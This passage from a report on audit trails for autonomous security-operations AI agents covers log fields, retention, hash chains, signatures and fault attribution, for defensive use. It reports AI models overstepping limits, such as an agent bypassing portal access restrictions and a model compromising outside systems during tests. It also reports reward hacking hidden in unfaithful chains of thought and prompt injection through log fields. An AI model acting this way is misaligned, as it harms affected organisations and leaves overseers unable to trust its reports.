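Microsoft's list is strongest on authority. Microsoft also warns that a log holding only the model's reply "looks present but is useless for forensics", and says the log should also include the tool calls and the authorisation decisions of other systems. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the decision, asking developers to record how the agent broke down its goal and which plans it rejected. A company that combined the two lists would cover most of the 02:14 record, but would still have to add versions and reversals.

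The thin record nearly meets AU-3 because it has an event type, a time, an outcome and two identities. According to NIST's explanatory text in STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records*, the remaining items can be source and destination addresses and the identifier of the user or process. If the system added a network address and a success flag, the company could plausibly claim compliance and still be unable to answer most of the manager's questions. AU-3 applies at the catalogue's low, moderate and high baselines, so a higher baseline doesn't by itself add the missing fields.

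FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, which gives the rules for cloud services sold to the US government, includes two related controls. AU-12 requires systems to be able to generate AU-3 records, but lets designated staff choose which types of event each component logs. A company could therefore log every suspension but not the searches that led to it.

AU-10, on non-repudiation, requires irrefutable evidence that "an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed certain actions. It is worded as if every process acts on behalf of a person. FedRAMP's minimum list of actions includes modifying data, which would cover suspending an account. For the 02:14 suspension, the company can truthfully enter the SOC manager as long as the field is labelled "granted by" and not "requested by".

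### Agent fields in common log formats

Most companies take their log fields from the format their tools already use. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that programs emit about their operation, now has fields for agents. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for an agent's ID, name and version, the model, the arguments and result of each tool call, the agent's instructions, and an ID that links the messages in a conversation. None of its generative-AI fields covers effective permissions, approval or reversal.

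A field in the standard may also stay empty. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the agent's ID and version when they are available, but makes the instructions and the messages sent to the model opt-in. A company that accepts the defaults will probably learn which agent ran but not what it had read. The fields may also change. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June and that they had no official release as of 21 August.

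The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared format for security logs. According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, version 1.8.0 in March 2026 added an optional set of fields describing the AI model and the context of its messages. lmodel's *Class*, a reference page generated from the schema, shows these fields attached to three kinds of event: API calls, access to a data store, and activity by a running program. Suspending a user normally falls under a fourth kind, Account Change. The log entry for the agent's request could therefore name the model in a standard field, but the identity system's entry for the suspension would have no such field, so an investigator would need the correlation ID to link the two.

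The word "agent" can mislead in OCSF, where the agent object describes monitoring or backup software installed on a computer, such as an EDR sensor, as lmodel explains. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has built its own extension for AI agents. Its *AOS tracing with OCSF* records an agent's use of a tool as an API call with the activity name "Agent Tool Use".

Some products go further in certain respects. GitHub's audit log marks agent events with `actor_is_agent` and records the session ID, if there is one, and the user who initiated the event. Those fields suit a coding agent working at a programmer's request better than a security agent that starts from an alert. Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, has a dedicated table for agent events converted to a common format.

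### What Microsoft's own logs hold

Microsoft states that all the triage agent's decisions, reasoning and actions appear as a decision tree in Defender, where analysts work through the queue, and also go into the audit logs of Purview, its compliance product. Such records should also appear in CloudAppEvents, a searchable Defender table. *Operational Notes on Microsoft Security Copilot Agents in Defender XDR*, a practitioner's account, reports activity there from only two agents, the triage agent (under its old name) and the Conditional Access Optimization Agent.

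This doesn't contradict Microsoft's statement, since the triage agent was one of the two. But an investigator who searched only that table would have missed the Threat Hunting Agent and others. A Microsoft guide now describes wider coverage, with agent invocations, tool executions and gateway calls all recorded in the table. Nobody appears to have repeated the practitioner's check publicly, and the guide's list of action types doesn't make clear which Security Copilot agents the table covers. A company can find out by running each of its agents once and searching the table for a record of the run.

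Microsoft's list of common properties for Purview records includes the agent's ID, name and version, the model's name and version, and every resource the AI read or changed. For each resource, the record can show whether access succeeded, whether a policy blocked it, and whether the system detected an attempt to plant instructions in the resource. The list has no property for the agent's effective permissions or for human approval. Microsoft also describes these as records of a user interacting with an AI application, so a company should check what records an unattended run produces.

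Those records identify each message only by a number and don't include the text of prompts and responses. To capture the text, a company has to configure policies in a separate Purview tool, Data Security Posture Management for AI. Microsoft's page on Security Copilot says that an administrator must first turn on the sharing of audit data with Purview, and can turn it off again. The list of properties, however, says that companies with auditing enabled need no extra steps. The Security Copilot page is the safer guide because it is more specific, and an administrator can check the setting in a minute.

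#### How long the records last

Purview keeps these audit logs for 180 days by default, and a company can set a longer period. The practitioner reports that Security Copilot's session data typically lasts 90 days if the company has no active paid capacity. Either period is long enough for the finance employee, who complains the same morning, but an alert that an agent wrongly closed may take much longer to come to light. If the agent dismissed a real intrusion on 10 January, Purview would by default delete the audit record around 9 July, and the company might not discover the intruder until August.

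Delays of about this length do occur. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and reached non-public files. Services Australia, the agency affected, received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. If the relevant records were kept for 90 days, its investigators would have had six days to copy them.

Defender keeps a list of the feedback that analysts have given the triage agent, with the original verdict, the correction, the resulting lesson, its author and the date. If an administrator removes the agent, Microsoft deletes this feedback but keeps the history of triaged incidents. An investigator could then see that the agent dismissed an email, but not check whether an analyst had taught it to. A company using the agent should export the feedback before removing it.

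#### Events that the documentation promised

Datadog, which sells security monitoring, tested whether Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, logged the events listed in its documentation (Datadog Security Labs, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). The researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours and searched the audit log. Four documented types of event were missing, including changes to the agent's authentication and to its detailed logging. Someone with editing rights could therefore have turned off the record of conversations without the audit log recording the change.

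Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. In November, Datadog found that the authentication and logging events had become unreliable again, and in March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Copilot Studio is a different product from the triage agent, and the gap may have closed since. The test is still worth copying because it takes about a day, and a team that skips it may not discover a missing event until an investigation.

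### Personal data and cost

A full record contains the finance employee's country and hotel, the hour and the mistyped passwords. An agent that triages phishing reads people's mail, and logging everything it reads creates a second copy that may be open to staff who had no right to see the original. OpenTelemetry warns that messages to and from the model are likely to contain personal data and that tool arguments may contain sensitive information. As Bengio and colleagues note, Google's approach to agent security treats logs as an attack surface that needs its own protection.

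The agent can store references to evidence instead of copies, as the 02:14 record does with the IDs of five sign-in entries. But a reference is useless once the original is deleted. If the company keeps the sign-in log for 90 days and the agent's record for 180, then for the last 90 days an investigator can read the verdict but can't look up the five entries behind it. The company therefore has to keep the cited entries for as long as the record that cites them, even if it deletes the rest of the log.

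A company can also hide names from people who don't need them. CloudScout's *Microsoft Purview* reproduces a Microsoft notice about an agent that triages insider-risk alerts, which concern possible theft or leaks by staff. That product pseudonymises users by default and controls access by role. The same arrangement would work in a SOC. Someone checking whether an agent suspends too many travellers' accounts could work from pseudonyms, while the person handling the finance employee's complaint could see the employee's name.

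The employee also benefits from a full record, which shows that the sign-ins were legitimate and that the company never connected its travel system. The thin record shows only that the account was suspended, which leaves some room to suspect the employee. When an agent can lock people out, privacy is a weak reason never to record the evidence, though it is a good reason to restrict who can read it and to delete it on schedule.

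The other objection is that auditing can slow a system and cost money. Yu lists slower performance as a drawback of the design's audit component, and Microsoft charges per record to audit AI applications made by other companies. Storage is probably the smaller part of the bill. If each investigation produced 100 kilobytes of text, an agent handling a thousand alerts a day would generate about 36 gigabytes a year. Processing and searching that text in a SIEM can cost far more than storing it.

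Random sampling doesn't work for an audit trail, although engineers often use it to save money when monitoring performance. Kovrr, a cyber-risk company, points out that keeping one record in a thousand can be enough to measure performance but loses 99.9% of the evidence about who authorised privileged actions. A sample that small would almost certainly omit the 02:14 suspension.

Goli proposes matching the detail of the log to the harm an agent can do, so that one that summarises public documents logs less than one that can change records or move money. This is sensible, but a SOC should be careful about what it counts as low risk. A wrongly closed alert rarely prompts a complaint, yet closures are an obvious candidate for less logging because they change no live system and happen many times a day. An agent that closes alerts on its own should therefore keep the evidence for every closure,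 even if the company logs less about the alerts that it passes to a person.

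## How far the audit trail can be trusted

The full record of the 02:14 suspension can answer the manager's questions only if it is accurate. The agent wrote much of it, and other parties may have had the means and a motive to change it afterwards. An intruder who took over the agent's server would want to delete the entries that reveal the intrusion, and an administrator who granted too broad a permission might want to alter the record of that grant.

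An audit trail should have four properties, and it can have any of them without the others.

| Property | Meaning | How the 02:14 record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the records since the system wrote them | Someone edits the owner of the network address a week later |
| Completeness | No record is missing | The agent also suspended a second account and logged nothing |
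| Authenticity | The named source wrote the record | An intruder adds an entry under the name `soc-agent-07` |
| Truth | The record describes what happened and why | The agent wrote "Password probably stolen", but something else led it to suspend the account |

Cryptography protects the integrity of an audit trail very well and its authenticity fairly well. It helps with completeness only if something other than the agent also keeps records, and it can't establish whether the entries are true.

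### A hash chain with three records

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash.

In a hash chain, each hash covers the current record and also the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

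Here H is the hash function, record(i) is the record at position i, and h(i) is the hash stored beside it. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). For part of the 02:14 run it could look like this, with invented four-character hashes in place of the 64 characters that the common function SHA-256 produces:

```
h(0) = 0000
record 1: read sign-in history       h(1) = H(0000, record 1) = 5c1e
record 2: address belongs to hotel   h(2) = H(5c1e, record 2) = a907
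record 3: suspend finance.employee   h(3) = H(a907, record 3) = 3fd2
```

Suppose someone changes "hotel" in record 2 to "known attacker" to make the suspension look better justified. A verifier, meaning any program that recalculates the chain, combines 5c1e with the altered record and gets, say, 71b4 instead of a907. If the forger also replaces the stored h(2) with 71b4, the mismatch moves to record 3, because H(71b4, record 3) isn't 3fd2. The log is tamper-evident, meaning a reader can detect later changes even if nothing prevents them.

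Deleting record 3 triggers no such warning. The hashes of records 1 and 2 are still correct, so the verifier accepts a chain that ends at a907. Detecting the deletion requires a copy of the last hash, 3fd2, kept outside the log. The same copy reveals the forgery if someone edits record 2 and recalculates every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, acknowledges that if a privileged user rewrites the whole log, the change can be detected only by comparing the log with such a copy.

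Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a chain of this kind. They edited or deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the chain alone revealed the change at every position except the last record. The 90% detection rate mostly reflects which positions they picked, but an intruder has most reason to remove the newest records. They also built internally consistent rival versions of the log, as a thorough forger would. Hashes published outside the log exposed all of these, but the chain alone exposed none.

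### Merkle trees, signatures and separate storage

A company doesn't need to send an outsider every hash. A Merkle tree condenses a batch of records into one. The system hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four records a, b, c and d:

root = H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) )

A change to any record changes the root. To prove that record c was in the batch, the company hands over c, H(d) and the combined hash of a and b, and an auditor recalculates the root from those. Somebody acting for the finance employee could therefore check the employee's record without reading about anyone else's sign-ins. For a batch of 100 records, the proof takes seven hashes.

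Hashes also ease the conflict between keeping evidence and deleting personal data. *aiAuthZ* calculates its chain from hashes of the content, so a company can erase an old entry's content and still verify the chain. Deleting whole entries is harder. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) advises companies either to keep the hashes that connect the remaining records or to accept that nobody can check the set of records from before a certain date.

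A hash doesn't show who wrote a record, because anyone can calculate one. The writer can add a digital signature using a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature on the 02:14 entry shows that something with access to the agent's private key signed exactly that text.

If the key is on the agent's own server, an intruder who takes over the server can sign false entries with it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that their system protects what the agent recorded before a break-in but can't guarantee that later entries are true. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in groups of agents, moves the keys out of the agent's reach. It places separate programs, called witnesses, at five points an agent has to pass to act, such as tool calls and memory writes. The witnesses sign what they observe with keys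 held in a protected area of the processor.

The company should also send its records to storage that the agent can't rewrite. Write-once storage accepts new records and prevents old ones from being changed or deleted for a set period, so the agent's account needs permission only to add entries. If the SOC manager who let the agent suspend people also administers the storage and can shorten that period, a reviewer has to trust the person whose decision is under review.

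### Actions that left no record

All of these methods protect existing records, but they don't show that every action was recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm whose agent sends documents by email. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and lists three outgoing emails, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. An account that only the agent could use would have ruled out the last possibility.

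Zhao also proves that signing can't close this gap, and the same reasoning applies to the SOC. Suppose the company states that its agent suspends accounts only after an alert, and an auditor has only the agent's log. In one possible history, the statement is true. A second history is identical except that the agent also suspended someone without an alert and left this out of its log. Both histories produce the same log, including the signatures, so any rule the auditor applies to the log must give the same verdict on both. A rule that confirms the statement will therefore be wrong in the second.

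Refuting the statement is easier, because it takes only one suspension by the agent that appears in the identity system's log but has no matching entry in a complete list of alerts.

In an experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's supporting software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

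A SOC often already has suitable outside records. The identity system logs suspensions, the case queue logs closures, and the SIEM can log searches. The company should compare these with the agent's log, looking for suspensions the agent didn't record and for recorded suspensions that never took effect. In the 02:14 case, event 5530917 in the identity system is better evidence of the suspension than any signature by the agent, because the agent didn't write that record.

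The witnesses in *HANSARD* also number the entries on each channel, so removing entry 42 leaves a visible gap between 41 and 43. Numbering doesn't reveal actions on a channel that no witness watches, because those actions never get a number.

### Blockchains and outside witnesses

In *Blockchain-Enabled Artificial Intelligence and AI Agents for Secure Data Sharing*, Verma (2026) proposes recording each security alert, a hash of its supporting data and the response on a blockchain, so that outsiders can verify what a security team did. A blockchain is a hash-chained ledger copied across many computers, whose operators agree on its contents through a shared procedure instead of trusting one party. The paper builds on four of Verma's earlier studies, none of which was originally about blockchains.

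A simpler arrangement is a write-once store with an outside witness. The witness could be an auditor, a timestamping service or a public log. It receives the latest hash at regular intervals, but never the records. The table compares what a verifier would notice under each arrangement.

| Event | Hash chain in the company's own database | Write-once store with outside witness | Hashes on a public blockchain |
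|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one old record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone deletes the newest records | No | Yes, if the witness already has their hash | Yes, if the company has already published their hash |
| Someone rebuilds the whole log | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent acts without logging it | No | No | No |
| The agent logs a false reason | No | No | No |

For these five events, the blockchain adds nothing to the simpler arrangement. It has an advantage when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a witness, for example when one company's agent delegated a task to another company's agent and each blames the other. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built a blockchain-based system for such disputes, say that hash chains with write-once storage are enough for internal audit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), another blockchain proposal, acknowledges that timestamping services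 and append-only logs may offer similar properties, but adds that people must still trust the operator if the operator controls the append-only log. This is why the simpler arrangement needs its outside witness.

The finance employee, their manager and the SOC all work for the same company, so they can agree on a witness. The supplier is an outsider, but its complaint is about a late payment, and the bank's records show when the money arrived.

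Cost is a weak argument against using a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one hash for every 100 records would cost $2.30 per 100,000 records on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the processing each publication needs but assumed the prices. They didn't run the simpler alternatives for comparison.

When the company publishes its hashes deserves more attention than the cost of publishing them. At one record a second, a batch of 100 fills in under two minutes, but an agent that handles a single alert at 02:14 may write a dozen records and then nothing for hours. Until the company publishes a hash covering those records, an intruder could delete them without leaving a mismatch. The company should therefore send the latest hash to its witness at fixed times, such as every minute, whatever kind of witness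 it uses. The witness can then also raise the alarm if the hashes stop coming.

### What a signature proves about people

Suppose the company wants to show that the SOC manager can't credibly deny responsibility for the suspension. The non-repudiation argument would run as follows:

1. The 02:14 entry carries a valid signature from the agent's key.
2. Only the agent could have used that key.
3. The agent was working as the company had set it up, and nobody else was steering it.
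4. The suspension in the signed entry really happened.
5. The SOC manager authorised that suspension.
6. Therefore the manager can't credibly deny responsibility for it.

Checking a signature shows only that it is valid. Whether the agent alone could use the key depends on how the company protected it. Copies may exist in configuration files and backups, and an administrator may be able to issue a replacement. A hardware device that signs without revealing the key eliminates most copies, but an intruder on the agent's server can still send the device data to sign.

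The signature also can't show that the agent was uncompromised. If a malicious instruction in an email led the agent to suspend a user's account, the agent would sign the entry as usual. The identity system's log can confirm that the suspension happened, but not what led to it.

The argument is weakest on authorisation. In one of Zhao's examples, the agent's log contains a confirmation that its own chat interface recorded under a user's name, but the authorisation server has no matching grant. Zhao quotes a draft IETF standard under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The fictional firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve, in advance, a grant naming the recipient and the attachment. An equivalent grant for the lockout would name the finance employee's account and the suspension, but none exists because the manager approved only a general power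 in March. Even a specific grant wouldn't show what the person approving it had understood.

The company can't credibly deny that its agent's credential was used to suspend the account, because two systems recorded it. The manager can truthfully deny ordering this suspension, but can't credibly deny granting the agent that power in March, provided the record of the grant is intact and shows a personal sign-in.

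A company could make an agent's sponsor responsible for everything signed with the agent's key. That might be a sensible policy, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence about who authorised the act.

### The agent's written reasons

Even if the log is unaltered, complete and correctly signed, the stated reason for the suspension, "Password probably stolen", might not be the real reason. The same is true of a chain of thought, the longer reasoning that a model may write out before it acts.

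*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which the model's written reasoning became a less reliable record of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for each attempt at a task, and it may find shortcuts that earn the score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google had a penalty for such shortcuts, and in this run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but not necessarily because the model took fewer of them. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

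Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the absence of such mentions in the first run.

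The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a triage agent's reasons are wrong. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, but it was already leaving out about one in nine at the start, before the penalty could take effect. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A SOC that trains its own agent could likewise score the verdicts but not the wording of the reasons.

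Reasoning can also become misleading even when training doesn't penalise it for mentioning shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models that used a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. With this penalty, models learned to cheat while their chain of thought described actually solving the problem. One plausible explanation is that the penalty kept the text close to what the model used to write, while the reward changed what it did.

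In some designs, the component that explains a decision isn't the one that made it. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a SOC system in which a small trained program chooses each step of an investigation from a list of five. A language model then writes a narrative explaining the choice to the analyst, and a second language model checks that the narrative cites enough evidence. This check can establish that the evidence would justify the choice, but not that it caused the choice, because the trained program works from 64 numbers summarising the network and never reads the narrative.

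Investigators may also have less reasoning to read in future. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action the model proposed and the action the system carried out, but they leave out the chain of thought, partly because it varies between model versions and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

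### Checking reasons and replaying decisions

The agent's reasons are worth keeping even though they may be unfaithful. They are easy to collect, and an investigator can check many of them against the rest of the audit trail. If the agent had written "no travel booking found", the investigator could see from the evidence field that this was misleading, because the agent couldn't search travel bookings. If it had written that the address belonged to a hotel, the investigator could confirm this from the stored lookup. Such checks can show that a reason is wrong, but otherwise they show only that it is consistent with what the agent had seen.

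The Google result supports this approach. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it could recognise a shortcut without the model admitting to it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. An investigator who has the tool calls and their results can look for clues there too.

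Replay can test a reason more directly. The investigator runs a copy of the agent with the same model, prompt, memory and alert, answers its tool calls from the stored results, and disconnects it from live systems so that it can't suspend anybody again. Because runs can differ, the investigator repeats the replay, say, twenty times, then changes one piece of evidence and does the same again. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

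| Evidence given to the agent | Suspensions in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As recorded on the night | 18 |
| Without the hotel lookup | 17 |
| Sign-in from a familiar country | 2 |
| With the travel booking added | 1 |

These numbers would suggest that the unfamiliar country mattered a great deal and the hotel hardly at all, regardless of what the agent wrote about either, and that a connection to the travel system would probably have prevented the lockout.

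Replaying an agent's decisions depends on records that many companies won't have. Vallabhaneni and colleagues log the network state, the chosen action and the version of the decision-making program for every decision, which is roughly what an investigator needs to rerun that program. An agent built on a vendor's language model is harder to rerun, because the vendor may have withdrawn the model. The stored results also cover only the searches the agent originally made, so if the replayed agent runs a different search, the investigator has no recorded result to give it.

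Even a good replay can show only what the agent tends to do with certain evidence, not what happened inside the run that locked the employee out. If the log omitted something the agent had read, such as a planted instruction, the replay omits it too. A suspension that never recurs in twenty runs would be a reason to look for missing evidence. The model might also behave differently if it recognises the replay as a test. Even if the agent suspends the account in 18 runs out of 20, people still have to decide whether it should lock someone out that readily in the middle of the night.

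## How errors are attributed

The audit trail shows that `soc-agent-07` suspended the finance employee's account, but the fault may lie elsewhere, such as in a data source that nobody connected. Attributing an error means finding which decision, component or omission led to the wrong action. If an investigator looks no further than the agent named in the log, the company may replace an agent that followed its instructions, and the replacement will make the same mistake.

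In one lockout, the audit log named the application that acted, but the error began elsewhere. On 19 April 2025, Microsoft's Entra ID blocked users in many organisations. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) traces one of these blocks through the audit log. At 05:01 UTC, an application called "MACE Credential Revocation" forced the user to sign in again, and Entra listed the user's credentials as leaked. Microsoft's support staff later told some customers that the company had mistakenly stored some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, in its internal logs. Microsoft cancelled those tokens as a precaution, they said, and accidentally generated alerts about compromised credentials in the process.

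The log showed the right application, but customers couldn't have found the fault in the log because the mistake happened inside Microsoft. Microsoft's explanation didn't quite match the log, since it dated the alerts to Sunday 20 April, a day after the block. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that users were getting different explanations from Microsoft.

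### Eight kinds of fault

The faults behind a security agent's wrong action fall into eight kinds, and one incident can involve several of them.

| Fault | Example | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | The agent reads a record showing that a laptop belongs to the employee, but calls the laptop unfamiliar | The evidence the agent read, compared with its conclusion |
| Missing context | Nobody connected the travel-booking system, so the agent can't see a trip | The list of connected sources |
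| Bad policy | A policy tells the agent to isolate any server that sends a lot of data, including the backup server | The policy version and who approved it |
| Excess permission | An agent meant to sort phishing reports can also delete mailboxes, and deletes one | The permissions in force and who granted them |
| Faulty vendor update | New detection rules classify a harmless program as malware | The versions before and after the update |
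| Wrong human feedback | An analyst marks a real phishing email as safe, and the agent later clears similar emails | The agent's memory and the history of corrections |
| Failed review | An analyst approves an isolation without opening the evidence | The approval, and how long the analyst took |
| Manipulation by an attacker | An intruder plants text in a log that leads the agent to close the alert | The exact text the agent read |

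An agent can reach a wrong conclusion because it misjudged the evidence it had or because it lacked context, and these errors need different repairs. A better model might have recognised the familiar laptop, but it still could not have found a travel booking without a way to search for it.

Attribution also depends on whose detection started the chain of events. For a false alert in Defender, Microsoft tells administrators to look up the "detection source". If the alert came from Microsoft's own detections, the customer reports the error to Microsoft. If it came from a custom indicator, such as a file or address that the customer chose to block, the customer has to correct its own list.

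To find out whether a fault contributed to an incident, an investigator can ask whether the incident would still have happened without it. A connection to the travel system would probably have prevented the 02:14 lockout. So would a policy that required approval at night, or a permission that excluded people who approve payments. The lack of each safeguard is a cause, so finding one cause doesn't rule out the others.

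The test counts too many things as causes, because the lockout also wouldn't have happened if the employee had typed the password correctly. It can also miss a fault when something else would have caused the same harm. If an old playbook would have suspended the account a minute later anyway, the lockout would have happened even without the agent's mistake, so the test doesn't count that mistake as a cause. To separate faults from other causes, the investigator needs a standard for what each party should have done.

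### Attackers who steer or provoke an agent

Attackers write much of what is in the logs that security agents read. Anyone who tries to sign in chooses the username that the system records, and a visitor to a website controls much of the request that the server logs. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster for the security conference DEF CON, Seymour warns that attackers can use such fields to suppress detections, create decoy investigations or direct the agent's tool calls. This technique is called prompt injection.

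A hijacked agent still uses its own credentials and permissions, so its log entries look normal. An investigator can tell manipulation from an ordinary wrong verdict only by reading what the agent read. If the agent was manipulated, the attacker is still only part of the explanation. The company may also have given the agent more permissions than it needed, or let it act on untrusted text without a separate check.

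In October 2026, attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of its internal AI tools, though the tool was not a security agent. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that they also staged a fake job interview and exploited a developer tool that had been altered. The thieves are to blame for the theft, but Binance still has to find out what let them use the AI tool.

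An attacker can also cause a wrongful lockout without hijacking anything. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes attackers who deliberately trigger automatic containment so that the defence locks out its own users. In a lab test reported in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez simulated attacks through several accounts in a small network, and Defender's automatic response disabled all 18 identities, including the local domain administrator. Nobody could then get into the domain, the group of accounts and machines the administrator managed.

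Defender's verdicts in the test were arguably right, since an attacker was using those accounts. The fault was in a policy that set no limit on the combined effect of the lockouts. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. It recommends keeping the feature on and says administrators can exclude particular users and reverse its actions, but an intruder who takes over an excluded account won't face automatic containment.

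### Real attacks closed as false alarms

Suppose a thief really had stolen the finance employee's password, but the agent decided the employee was travelling and closed the alert. This is an error of omission. Nobody loses access, so nobody complains, and the company may not discover the mistake until a payment goes missing.

Some attacks also move slowly enough that no single alert looks serious, and SANS recommends severity rules designed for such attacks. Without these rules, an agent could judge each alert reasonably on its own and still miss the attack. The fault would then lie in the policy that made it judge the alerts separately. An investigator has to check whether any alert reached the agent, because the agent would also miss the attack if a detection rule never fired.

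Evidence of an incident can go unread long after it is recorded. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, describes a case involving AI models under test, not security agents. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude had compromised the real systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April 2026. Anthropic already had the transcripts but did not find the incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

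Discovering errors late leaves investigators with fewer records and distorts error counts. A company that counts only complaints and reversals will count wrongful lockouts but miss real alerts that the agent closed. If it then adjusts the agent to reduce complaints, the agent will probably close more alerts, including some real ones.

Rechecking a random sample of closed cases helps, but the sample has to be large. If one closure in 500 is wrong, a sample of 100 has about an 82% chance of containing no errors. The company would need to recheck about 1,500 closures to have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the error.

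### SecODD and limits declared in advance

A standard written after an incident may suit whoever writes it. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose that companies declare the standard beforehand, and they adapt the idea from the regulation of self-driving cars. A car's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself. The equivalent for a security agent is its operating envelope, which has four dimensions:

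ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

A stands for the types of asset, T for periods of time, D for levels of data sensitivity and P for permitted responses. The envelope is the set of combinations in which the agent may act alone. A response that is acceptable on a test machine can therefore be out of bounds on a production server. Kang and colleagues give this example:

| Dimension | Inside the envelope | Outside it |
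|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production machines; sandboxed accounts | Production access roles; customer-facing services |
| Time | Supervised normal operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, deployments and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation; change policies across several organisations |

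A company can also declare conditions that temporarily expand what the agent is allowed to do. For example, it might let the agent isolate a production machine when there are strong signs of ransomware and recent proof that the relevant systems are in their expected state.

The framework also puts the agent in one of four control states:

- In the advisory state, s0, the agent proposes an action and a person approves it.
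- In the reversible state, s1, it acts alone, but staff must be able to undo the action within a set time. Microsoft's automatic device isolation would probably fit here, because Microsoft limits it to the affected device and to a fixed period, and staff can release the device sooner.
- In the high-impact state, s2, it takes serious actions that people have authorised in advance and must review afterwards.
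- In the halt state, s3, staff have suspended the agent and reduced its authority to a minimum.

Alarms, overrides and failed checks on updates can change the agent's state. For instance, a company might return an agent to the advisory state whenever its information about planned maintenance is out of date.

Intervention probability measures whether people could have stopped the agent:

P_int = Pr(a qualified person overrides the agent within τ, given its state and the time)

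Here τ is the time limit for an override. Kang and colleagues would estimate the probability from records of how quickly people acknowledge alerts, whether the override channel works and who is on call. If a company ran 40 night-time drills with a five-minute limit, and a qualified person overrode the agent in time in two of them, the estimate for nights would be 0.05.

#### Who had to do what

The framework records each party's role, authority and duties, and the evidence the party must be able to produce. Kang and colleagues fill in this table for three parties, including a managed security provider, which is an outside firm that monitors systems for its customers.

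| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company using the agent, through its SOC supervisor | Demand a change of control state; trigger the safe state; suspend the agent's level of autonomy | Write and update the envelope; approve high-impact actions; rehearse overrides and rollbacks | Envelope versions; approval logs; records of drills and halts |
| AI security vendor | Push safety updates; report drift; retire playbooks | Test the agent within its envelope; disclose known limits; deliver updates on time | Model and policy versions; proof of updates; test reports; component identifiers |
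| Managed security provider | Trigger an incident report; hold actions that await approval | Monitor as agreed; preserve data; cooperate with investigators | Escalation logs; performance reports; incident statements; handover of evidence |

An investigator can use the table to look for a duty that a party had the authority to carry out but didn't. If a vendor failed to disclose a defect it knew about, the envelope and drill records of the company using the agent might all be in order.

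Seven due-care conditions apply in full to high-impact agents, and all seven must hold:

1. The company has declared a versioned envelope and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and review them within the time limit.
3. Independent evaluators have attacked the agent and watched it in shadow mode, where it makes decisions but can't carry them out.
4. Tamper-evident logs cover the inputs, versions, scores, commands, overrides and updates.
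5. The company installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
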